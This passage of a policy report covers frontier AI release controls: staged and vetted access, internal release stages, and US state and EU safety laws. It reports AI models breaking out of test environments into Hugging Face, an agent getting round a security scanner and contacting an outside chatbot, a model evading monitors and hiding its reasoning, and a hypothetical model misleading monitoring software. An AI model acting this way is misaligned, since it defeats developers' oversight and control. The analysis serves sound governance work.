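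The events of November 2026 don't settle the question. Anthropic declared a crossing nine months after it removed the threat of a compulsory pause, as Karnofsky would have predicted. But the declaration appeared in a document for investors, where a misleading statement can lead to lawsuits, and came five days after METR published its assessment. Either fact could explain it. METR also found Anthropic's reports too reassuring or poorly supported twice after the pause commitment had gone, so a compulsory pause can't have caused those problems.

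Better evidence would come from comparing the company's decisions with those of outsiders who see the same material. If triggers distort judgement, the company should take the more reassuring view more often, and the difference should grow with the severity of the consequences for the company. If the two sides disagreed about eight thresholds with severe consequences, and each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, the chance of the company being more reassuring every time would be one in 256. Outsiders may simply be more cautious, so the comparison also needs thresholds with minor consequences. A similar gap on those would suggest a difference in temperament, while a gap only on the thresholds with severe consequences would suggest that the trigger had distorted the company's judgement.

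Investigators could also use internal records to compare the date when a company's researchers first estimated that a model had probably crossed a threshold with the date when the company declared it, both before and after February 2026. Drafts would show whether estimates fell as they moved up to the people responsible for revenue. Mowshowitz backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic's evidence on acceleration, which would be one way to get such records.

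The most direct test would be for a company to give the same test results to two randomly chosen groups of qualified reviewers and ask each whether the model had crossed the threshold. The company would tell one group that a "yes" meant a pause of several months, and the other that it meant an extra chapter in the next risk report. If the first group said "yes" much less often, the trigger would be distorting the measurement. The reviewers would need to include people whose jobs or shares depended on the answer, because Karnofsky was worried about their judgement.

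## Staged release with limits on use

Fixed triggers and risk reports both require a company to judge a model before many people have used it. Staged release postpones part of that judgement by starting with a few users, or with some features switched off.

Suppose, with invented figures, that tests predict one serious failure per million sessions, and that the developer expects 50 million sessions a month. A full launch would cause about 50 failures in the first month if the tests are right, and about 1,000 if the true rate is 20 times higher. If the developer allowed only a million sessions that month, it would see about one failure if the tests are right and about 20 if the rate is 20 times higher. It could decide beforehand to stop the release at four failures. That rule would stop the release about one time in 50 if the tests are right, and almost every time if the rate is 20 times higher.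 The drawback is that people would have to do without the other 49 million sessions for a month, or use an older model.

A usage cap limits harm while the developer collects data from real users. More testing before launch can't provide that data, and monitoring a full launch provides it only as the harm happens. When the risk is hacking, defenders can also use the model to repair their software before attackers get anything similar.

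### From GPT-2 to vetted access

OpenAI tried a version of this in February 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, and held back the rest for fear of misuse. MIT Technology Review reported that in May OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" for publishing progressively larger versions. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI's reasoning that the delay would leave time to analyse risks and that findings from the smaller models would inform decisions about the larger ones. OpenAI released a version half the size of the full model in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

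In August OpenAI wrote that it could change its plan for releasing the full-size model if one of its research partners reported a finding or if people used the half-size model maliciously. It did not specify how much misuse would lead it to do so. Other groups released larger models that autumn, but OpenAI kept to its plan so that the field would have one complete example of a staged release to study. Some researchers thought the approach was a sensible precaution, while others thought it was a publicity stunt.

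The GPT-2 release had two weaknesses as a test of staged release. OpenAI published the weights at each step, so it could not withdraw them later. The evidence for each release also came from a smaller model, which might lack whatever made the larger one dangerous. Developers now mostly keep the model on their own servers and vary who may use it and for what.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a pilot of identity-based access that began in February 2026. A request to find vulnerabilities in some code looks the same whether it comes from the code's owner or an attacker, so OpenAI decided to check who was asking. By August the program had two tiers, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models without the filters that normally screen cybersecurity requests, and Daybreak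 Red gives them models trained for security research. On a set of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), the general model GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% without Blue access and 2.0% with it, because the model itself still refused most of them. The Red model complied with 95%.

Applicants must prove their identity, sign legal declarations and keep to approved uses, and OpenAI monitors their accounts. Since September individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device for logging in. A stolen password is therefore not enough to log in, although a user can still lend someone both the password and the key. OpenAI and Anthropic run similar programmes for life scientists.

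The remaining limit would be a rate limit, which caps the number of requests an account can make in a given time. If 200 organisations were each limited to 500 sessions a month, the total could not exceed 100,000 a month, the same as the cap calculated earlier from 100,000 clean trials. OpenAI's and Anthropic's main announcements on restricted cyber access describe limits on who may use the models and for what, but they give no maximum number of sessions, so outsiders can't calculate how many failures to expect.

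### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. It had found the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing code, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. It therefore limited access to selected organisations, about 50 at first, under its Project Glasswing programme. Companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software had priority, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

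Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners in the first stage had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the bottleneck was now checking and patching them. This was evidence of the model's benefits, but general release depended on the risk of misuse.

Anthropic had made that release conditional on new safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had. One week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic now judged the safeguards "robust enough for a general release". The decisive tests may have finished that week, or the earlier statement may have been loosely worded, but nobody outside the company could tell because it had not published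 a pass mark.

Anthropic kept the less restricted version, Mythos 5, limited to vetted partners and had no clear timeline for a broader programme. It did the same in November, offering one underlying model to the public as Fable 5.2 and to vetted organisations as Mythos 5.2.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the public faster, but with some of its abilities held back. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level for hacking ability in its safety framework. As evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working exploits. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, it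 broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

In response, OpenAI reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue members to follow. Other users could ask for a secure code review but not for an exploit, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI refused a wider range of requests from accounts it considered risky. It released the model itself to Daybreak organisations first, on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT users and developers due to get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI said it would keep adjusting the safeguards and expand access for defenders, but it did not say what result would lead it to open the advanced features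 to more people, or give a date for doing so.

### OpenAI's reviews between stages

A developer can also release a model in stages inside the company. OpenAI tightened its rules after July 2026, when models under test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes three stages. Before a model moves to the next stage, it has to pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. The table draws on an account by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

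| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated machines without internet access | Isolation and monitoring | Tests of how the model behaves and how easily staff can monitor it |
| Staff use | The internet, staff chat, source code and internal systems | Training, filters and monitoring | More safety tests, simulated attacks, a review of alerts from staff use and, for the most capable models, outside testing |
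| Public release | Customers' tasks and systems | Training, filters and investigation of misuse | None; vetted programmes still restrict the riskiest abilities |

Before staff use a model, developers can simulate its deployment using employees' past coding tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in more than 54,000 such tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

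OpenAI provides the best example here of a small release stage catching a problem, since only its own staff were using the model at the time. It describes a new model, able to work for long periods, that got round a security scanner while helping an employee and openly explained that it was doing so. Each step looked acceptable, but nobody would have approved the result. After incidents like this, OpenAI stopped staff from using the model, turned the failures into new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

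A small stage limits harm only if the developer can shut it down quickly. On 20 September an agent in training got through a gap in OpenAI's network and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person started investigating three minutes later, but the job kept running for about two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

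The standard a model must meet to pass a review is less clear. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires severe risks to be "sufficiently minimized" before release. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions. In September OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). Ideally these would be safety cases, which are full, evidence-backed arguments about the risk and are already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star", so for now reviews are taking place before the standard they are meant to apply is ready.

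### What a clean first stage proves

Months of trouble-free use by vetted defenders is weak evidence that the public version's filters will hold, because vetted users are a poor sample of the public. If one member of the public in 10,000 wants to write malware, a random group of 2,000 people would have only an 18% chance of including such a person, and vetting lowers that chance further. A developer would therefore probably see no misuse in the first stage whether or not its safeguards worked. The vetted group may also be using a version with fewer safeguards. Daybreak Blue removes filters that ordinary users face, and Mythos users work without some of the restrictions in Fable.

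Developers can address this by choosing first users who suit the question. To find out whether filters stop attackers, a developer can pay people to attack the filters. To study sycophancy or lying about tools, it can release the model to a random sample of ordinary users, but it must measure the behaviour, which OpenAI did not do in its GPT-4o trial. Vetted experts are more useful for studying what a model does without permission, because this behaviour doesn't require a malicious user and the long, difficult jobs experts give the model create more opportunities for it.

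A clean record also depends on someone keeping logs and being able to interpret them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company stores Mythos conversations for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, but some security customers who already had an exemption can keep it for now. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to try. A month without flags is therefore weaker evidence for Astra than for the older model. Some harms may also appear only after the developer has lifted the cap, as when a criminal obtains an exploit in March and uses it in June.

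Commercial pressure pushes developers to lift limits early, but a first stage lasting a few days can reveal only obvious faults, not those that are rare or slow to appear. Astra's staggered launch annoyed customers, and OpenAI's chief executive apologised and promised broader access soon, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. However, OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and it kept the most dangerous features restricted despite the complaints. Anthropic was still limiting Mythos to vetted organisations seven months after announcing it.

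There are also good reasons to widen access. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers will need the best cyber tools, but by June it had given access to about 200 organisations. It also expected many competitors to have similar models within six to twelve months. Once attackers can get the same abilities elsewhere, a cap on access prevents much less harm but still keeps some defenders from using the model.

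Open weights are a harder problem, because a cap needs a host to enforce it. In 2026 a US export control directive suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations with the government's approval. If the weights had been public, nobody could have recalled the copies people had already downloaded. The developer of an open model can still run it on its own servers first, under a cap, and publish the weights last. Publishing the weights requires much stronger evidence than the earlier stages. Users can remove the safeguards, so the developer has to test the model without them. The number of uses is also unlimited, so no finite number of clean trials can show that the expected number of failures will stay below a fixed total. Publishing the weights of a model that could help cause a catastrophe may never be justified.

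### A rule for lifting the cap

OpenAI and Anthropic could fairly reply that they can't write the lifting rule in advance, because they don't yet know what early users will teach them. OpenAI said as much when it started its February pilot. That is a good reason to let the tests change, but a developer can still name the evidence it needs now, who will judge it, and what happens if it doesn't arrive. For a hosted model that writes exploits, with 200 organisations making 500 sessions a month each, a checkable rule might contain the following (the figures are illustrative):

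- **The next step.** The developer may double the number of organisations to 400, with the same monthly limit for each.
- **Evidence from use.** A frozen measurement procedure has covered at least 200,000 sessions and found no case of the model acting outside its authorised scope. Unlogged sessions don't count.
- **Evidence from attack.** Outside testers have spent 1,000 hours attacking the exact safeguards that the new users will have, without finding a method that defeats them across most forbidden requests.
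- **A waiting period.** At least three months have passed since the last increase, so that late harms have some time to surface.
- **The decision.** An outside assessor confirms the counts and has to agree to the increase. OpenAI began hosting assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and organisations like these could do the job if a developer gave them that power.
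- **The default.** If any evidence is missing, the cap stays where it is. If the model acts outside its scope, the developer returns to the previous cap within 24 hours and the count starts again.

The developer would publish the rule before the first user gets access, and publish the counts with each decision. It would also have to decide how fast to expand access. If the number of organisations doubled every three months, going from 200 to 100,000 would take more than two years, far longer than the six to twelve months in which Anthropic expected others to catch up. The rule could allow larger steps as the evidence grows. If the main purpose of the cap is to give defenders time to patch their software, the rule could instead set an end date for the cap, but the attack tests should still apply on that date.

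## Disclosure laws and incident reporting duties

A developer that publishes a rule for lifting a cap and then ignores it usually faces only criticism. But since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek a fine if they don't. A lifting rule included in that framework would bind the developer. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union imposes duties that apply whatever a company has promised.

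### The case for "trust but verify"

Under these state laws, a company can release a model without permission. It chooses its own safeguards and publishes them. The state then holds the company to what it published, forbids misleading statements about it, and collects reports of the most serious incidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called this approach "trust but verify". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53, the narrower law now in force, in September 2025.

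In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the approach as an alternative both to legislating too soon, which may entrench rules that don't work, and to waiting, which may leave society exposed. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management but makes them disclose the evidence behind it. Officials check the companies' claims, and legislators can use what they learn to write better rules. Since finishing their work on the report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports.

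The worry about acting too soon is reasonable. A law passed in 2024 might well have set a pass mark on the biology question sets that most developers then used, leaving the state to enforce a test that its own experts had stopped trusting. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a similar point in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

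The laws also address part of the problem with voluntary promises. A large developer must have a framework, and it knows that its large competitors must have one too. But a competitor can still write a weaker one, so the commercial pressure that Karnofsky described remains.

### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A model trained with less computing is exempt, however capable it is. Most of the duties apply only to covered companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

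The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, the security of model weights, and the risks from models used internally. The law doesn't set any thresholds or define an acceptable level of risk. A company could apparently satisfy the requirement on outside evaluators by explaining that it seldom uses them.

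With each new or substantially modified model, the company publishes a transparency report, which can be part of the system card. Large developers include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

A developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

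- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

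"Catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The public can't obtain the reports under the state's records law. From 2027, the office will send the governor and legislature a yearly summary without company names.

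The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to provide a required document or report, makes a misleading statement, or doesn't follow its own framework. The law doesn't specify whether a breach lasting 30 days is one violation or 30. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the section on fines doesn't apply to them.

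California requires no audit, so the state may depend on employees to report a breach. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and update them monthly on its response. Other employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

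New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendments brought the law close to California's and defined large developers by revenue. But developers must report incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's, to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can also make rules, and that power could eventually matter more than the deadline.

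Sources differ on when the 72 hours start. Under Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), they start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a duty to report whenever the developer reasonably believes that one has occurred. If an engineer finds strong evidence of an incident on 1 March and a committee confirms it on 21 March, the report is due on 24 March under the memo but could be due on 4 March under the Senate's description.

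The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to report an incident to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that it has occurred. This duty begins in January 2027, and the duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

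The yearly audit is the main addition in Illinois. The auditor can read the unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit but can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied and describes any material deviations. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Illinois requires audits from 2028, two years earlier than a previous draft of California's SB 53 would have. The 2030 date in that draft was meant to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

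The three laws may in practice set a national standard, since few large developers would withdraw from all three states. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed this as "reverse federalism". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. However, KPMG (2026) warns that the federal government may challenge or override state AI laws, so the standard is not secure.

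### The EU's duties and its Code of Practice

GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that the three state laws together resemble the EU's approach. They do have much in common, but the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets the content of the main duties itself instead of leaving it to the company. Even if its own framework promises very little, a developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must test the model by current methods, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

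The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can designate other models. The Act has no revenue test. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) spells out how to carry out these duties. Signing it is voluntary. A signatory can point to the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while other developers have to show this in some other way. The Code's safety chapter contains several parts of a deployment condition:

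1. The developer defines measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and decides how much risk it will accept.
2. Before release it compares the model with those tiers, leaving a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, it must take measures such as restricting the model or not releasing it.
3. It gives a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
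4. After release it monitors the model, for example through user feedback and bug bounties, and gives independent evaluators free access.
5. If new evidence materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, it has to update the report. It must normally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

Each developer still chooses its own tiers, so two signatories may define them differently. But the AI Office can question whether a tier is adequate, which California's attorney general has no clear power to do.

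The EU's definition of a serious incident is much wider than the American one. It covers a single death, serious harm to one person's health, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the Code, signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other cases. They must send updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved.

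These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

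The table compares the four regimes. Its New York fines come from an encyclopedia entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, and its Illinois fines come from a summary by Carahsoft, which supplies technology to governments.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
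| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Presumed over 10²⁵ |
| Revenue test for the fullest duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
| Reportable harm | Mostly catastrophic or involving injury | Close to California's | Same as California's | Includes one death or serious injury |
| First report | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
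| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly audit | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

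### The White House accord

There is no comparable federal law, but on 29 September 2026 companies signed a set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

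The deadlines are in an awkward order, because an auditor hired in December will have no common standard to audit against until the end of January and may have to start from the company's existing controls. The auditor can make up for the late start if the standards turn out to be demanding, but if they are vague, the companies will have met all three deadlines without anyone finding out whether their controls work.

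The commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline does not breach a federal licensing condition or owe a fine under the accord. None of the three deadlines concerns a test result, a limit on a released model or an incident. A developer could hire an auditor, ignore all the auditor's findings and still do what it agreed to do by 31 December.

State law might supply some of the missing enforcement. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company that claimed to have a working safety team when it had only a list of names could break that rule, although it would have a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

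California can also accept federal rules or guidance on incident reporting in place of its own, if they are at least as strict. A developer that chooses this route and then fails to follow the federal document violates state law. Even non-binding federal guidance could therefore become enforceable in California. The standards due in January would qualify only if they covered incident reporting as well as internal controls and the state designated them.

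### One test finding under each regime

Suppose that before release, a developer tests how a new model handles long jobs by giving it 10,000 office tasks. In 12 of them, the model misleads the developer's monitoring software about what it is doing. This hypothetical developer and its model are large enough for all four regimes to cover them.

In California, the finding's effect on the release depends almost entirely on how the developer worded its framework. Suppose the developer committed to keeping any model that shows this behaviour in more than one task in 1,000 off the open internet. This model's rate is 1.2 in 1,000, so releasing it with internet access would expose the company to a fine. If the developer promised only to "take such results into account", it can summarise the 12 cases in its transparency report, as long as the summary isn't misleading, and release the model as planned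 without addressing them.

The test result might also be a reportable incident. The law excludes tests designed to elicit deception, but this one was designed to measure endurance. However, the behaviour must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer could reasonably argue that 12 misreported office tasks don't. The developer makes that judgement first, and if it decides that the result doesn't qualify, the state may never learn that the question came up.

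When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, California's position was that the event did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is probably because, under the law's definitions, a break-in that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage can hardly qualify unless the model deceived its own developer.

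From 2028, the same finding would also go to an auditor under Illinois law. The auditor could report that the developer had released the model in breach of its own limit, but only if the developer's framework set one. In the EU, the developer would have to consider the finding when assessing and reducing the model's risks, whatever its framework promised. If it had signed the Code, it would also have to explain to the AI Office why the remaining risk was acceptable.

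EU law may be weaker during testing, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this puts incidents like the July break-in beyond the law's reach (The Next Web, 2026, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*).

If customers give the released model a million tasks a month, it would mislead monitoring software 1,200 times a month at the rate found in the test. None of the state laws requires the developer to act on that number unless its own framework does. If the monitoring software belongs to a customer, the category for deception doesn't apply. In the EU, the number could undermine the developer's reasons for accepting the risk, in which case a signatory would have to update its report on the model. The Commission could then investigate and require restrictions. This is the closest any of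 the four regimes comes to a trigger threshold, but officials decide whether to act, and there is no fixed number at which they must.

If one of those 1,200 cases causes a serious and irreversible failure of a power grid, in the EU a signatory must report it within two days. In Illinois, the developer would have to work out whether anyone was hurt, whether it had lost control of the model and whether the damage was catastrophic.

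The state laws give a propensity finding legal force mainly when the behaviour could contribute to a catastrophe. A framework in the legal sense covers only catastrophic risk. With the weekly trigger for lying about tools described earlier, a company's promise to withdraw a model after 40 flags might therefore not be enforceable, even if the company put it in the same document as its framework. The sycophantic GPT-4o update would have raised the same problem.

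### Objections and replies

Critics object most to companies writing their own obligations. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* also objects to companies judging their own performance. The audits in Illinois address the problem of companies judging themselves, but not the problem of companies writing their own rules, because the auditor checks each company against that company's own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out.

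The laws may even discourage precise commitments. A company that promises to restore the previous model within 24 hours risks a fine if it takes 30, so a cautious lawyer will prefer to promise "appropriate and timely measures", which carries almost no risk. The frameworks were already vague when Stelling and colleagues scored them.

Singer and colleagues reply that companies have the expertise and that officials can learn from the evidence. This is a good argument against writing every limit into a statute now, but a weaker one for letting a company publish a framework with no limits. The Carnegie report itself describes the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California still has to make. New York's new office could also use its rulemaking power to ask for more detail. ARI (2026) proposes minimum federal standards that define an adequate framework. Companies could still choose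 their methods, but their commitments would have to meet those standards.

Companies can also change their frameworks, and SB 53 gives them 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and their reasons. A developer could raise a limit on Monday, release a model on Tuesday that would have exceeded the old limit, and tell the public almost a month later. The attorney general might argue that an unpublished limit doesn't count, but the law doesn't specify which version applies in the meantime. Requiring developers to publish changes before they take effect, except those that make safeguards stricter, would close this gap with little extra work.

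A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the binding document. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it would use a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The state probably couldn't have fined Anthropic for dropping its pause commitment two months later, although falsely claiming to follow the voluntary policy could still count as a misleading statement.

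The Carnegie paper favors flexibility because AI changes so quickly, and some changes to frameworks are plainly improvements. Anthropic, for example, had good reasons to replace tests that its models had outgrown. When developers must publish their reasons for a change, officials and competitors can examine them, whereas a purely voluntary policy need not provide any. But a duty to explain a weaker limit constrains a developer much less than a duty to keep the old one until somebody else agrees to the change.

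The narrow definition of an incident is harder to defend. Many people had expected such a law to cover incidents like the July break-in, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, now thinks Newsom should have accepted the original draft, Pho reports. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's incident, other developers found similar ones that nobody had discovered or disclosed. They also describe a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm (a program that spreads itself between computers) that changes its strategy as it goes. A duty that covers only the largest models would miss an attack like that if the models behind it were small enough.

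The Carnegie report largely agrees with the critics on this point. It accepts that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and it describes SB 53 as a first step. Supporters of a narrow definition can fairly object that a small office can't read 1,200 reports a month about one model. But the developer could report frequent, minor failures as a single count in the quarterly summary it already owes the state, and file individual reports only for actual break-ins or escapes from a test environment, even if nobody was hurt.

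A report is also of limited use if nobody can reconstruct what happened. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) notes that the state laws require a report but don't require any particular investigation afterwards or specify what evidence the developer must keep. California's form asks for the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. A developer could complete it in four sentences and delete the logs on its usual schedule. If the developer had to preserve the model version, the relevant logs and the grader's output from the moment the reporting period begins, an investigator would at least have some evidence to examine.

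## Whether test results predict behaviour in use

The illustrative condition on lying about tools began with a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 conversations. If a forecast like that is far too low, the trigger fires even though the model hasn't got worse, and if it is far too high, the trigger misses a real deterioration. Most test scores aren't forecasts, so nobody can say afterwards how wrong they were. Deployment simulation does produce forecasts, and Williams and colleagues at OpenAI checked theirs against live traffic for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

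### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Safety tests commonly use prompts that somebody invented, or chose because earlier models handled them badly. A deployment simulation uses an ordinary sample of what users type. It has five steps:

1. The developer draws a random sample of recent user messages, keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close to the live product as the developer can make it.
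3. An automated auditor searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, freezes a grader prompt for each behaviour and counts the flags. The share of replies flagged is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on the new model's real conversations and reports how close each forecast came.

The simulation covers one reply per conversation, so it can't show how users and the model affect each other over a long exchange. Simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary trials.

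Eleven of the study's 20 behaviours were forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task. About 700,000 of the 1.3 million conversations were with GPT-5.4, the newest of the four models. Only GPT-5.4 was a real test of forecasting, because OpenAI already had the outcomes for the older models when it made their forecasts.

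In that trial, OpenAI registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulator more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when people had been using the model for over a month. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so they could not have adjusted the forecasts to fit. But a regulator setting a condition at launch would have had only the March forecasts.

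### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's set of challenging prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The other was to assume that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one.

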